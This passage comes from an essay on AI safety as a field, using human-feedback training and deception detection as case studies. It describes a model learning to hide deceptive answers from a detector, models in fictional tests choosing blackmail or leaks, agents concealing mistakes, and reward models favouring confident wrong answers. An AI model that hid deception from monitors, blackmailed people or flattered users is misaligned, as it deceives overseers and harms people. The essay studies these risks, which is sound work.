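This was one person's guess about a movement that is only partly about AI, and the few decades aren't over. Still, the distinction applies well to AI safety. A paper can describe a benchmark or a training method in enough detail for a stranger to use it. The habit of asking how a clever system might defeat the benchmark is harder to write down, and newcomers mostly learn it from experienced colleagues.

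Some people in AI safety already regret how far the field has adapted to machine learning. One alignment researcher wrote a paper to explain the field's ideas in machine learning terms, but later thought much less of the effort and called funders' pressure to do such work a significant mistake. The researcher acknowledged that people in machine learning are good at making alignment researchers more precise.

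Both sides can find support in cybernetics, because engineers needed automatic control but no discipline needed a joint account of machines, minds and societies. Applying the same test to AI safety means asking what its adopters need for their own purposes.

### A tool that spread

Training from human feedback began largely as safety research. People often can't specify exactly what they want from an AI system, but they can recognize it. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of the method, which developers later adapted to language models.

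People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. Developers then train the language model to write answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior.

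Developers adopted the method quickly because it made chatbots more useful. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, and *A genealogy of AI safety* says it succeeded and "dissolved into mainstream ML". No group of safety specialists could have applied it to products with more than a billion users.

It is harder to say how much safety came with it. Ren and colleagues found that tests of human preference mostly track capability, but they compared different models and did not isolate the effect of the training. They also found that calibration error was on average 11.5 percent higher in chat models than in base models, which have not yet had training for conversation. That training includes steps besides human feedback, so human feedback may not be the cause. But the finding shows that a model can become more pleasant to use and worse at judging its own certainty.

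The method also depends on people recognizing a good answer. If they prefer a wrong answer that sounds confident to a correct one that sounds hesitant, the reward model learns that preference and the language model learns to satisfy it. Bo and colleagues complain that the method treats people as a training signal instead of studying them. A company can collect millions of choices without learning why people made them or how the resulting chatbot affects its users.

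The problem gets worse when models do work that people can't check. Research on this problem, called scalable oversight, makes up 113 of the 2,182 safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, or about 5 percent. In 2024 Ren and colleagues noted that the subject was popular with effective altruists at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but that most other AI researchers had shown little interest in it.

Human feedback supports both views of dispersal. Its adopters improved the tool and used it on a scale its inventors could not have managed alone. But they had less reason to study failures that customers don't notice. The tool's spread did little harm because some specialists, disproportionately from the AI safety community, kept working on those failures.

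### A question that may need specialists

It is harder to find out whether a model is hiding its aims. Suppose a detector flags 100 of a model's 1,000 answers as deceptive. The developer trains the model to avoid setting off the detector, which then flags only 10. The model may have become more honest, or it may still give 100 deceptive answers and have learned to hide 90 of them from the detector.

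The developer's results look identical in both cases, and Chris Cundy's experiment with deception detectors suggests that the second case is a real danger. To tell the two apart, someone has to design another test and keep it out of training. A product team satisfied with the first result has little reason to fund this work.

More capable models probably won't solve the problem by themselves. Wang and colleagues put 21 models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. The models that knew more tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behavior) but do better at customer service tasks (+0.60). These situations don't test directly for hidden aims, and 21 models is a small sample. But the results suggest that developers can make a model better at its job without making it more trustworthy.

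Few researchers present work on scheming and deception at conferences. *Whose Safety?* classifies only 14 papers in six years as mainly about these topics, and there were 34 in the separate count of three conferences. If the specialists at places such as Apollo Research moved to other subjects, the total number of safety papers would hardly change, so the usual measures of growth would not show the loss.

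The question may not need its own field, however. Computer security experts and financial auditors already deal with people who try to look innocent, and could adapt their methods. Interpretability researchers are developing tools that might expose a hidden aim. Companies have more reason to care than they did a few years ago, because an agent that conceals its mistakes is a bad product, and their agents' break-ins in 2026 brought unwelcome publicity. But somebody still has to work on deception long enough to learn how each new test fails, and a researcher who writes one paper on it between other projects is unlikely to.

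This question has survived better in policy than at the conferences. *Whose Safety?* points out that most large AI developers' published safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Those subjects are among the rarest in its count of papers.

A written requirement is a poor substitute for expertise, though. A company could comply with a rule about loss of control by running a test that a deceptive model would easily pass. Regulators would need people who understood deception well enough to notice, and someone would have to train them. Hidden aims therefore give a stronger reason to oppose dispersal than human feedback does. Developers had commercial reasons to spread human feedback, but they may have no reason to look for deception that their own tests don't detect.
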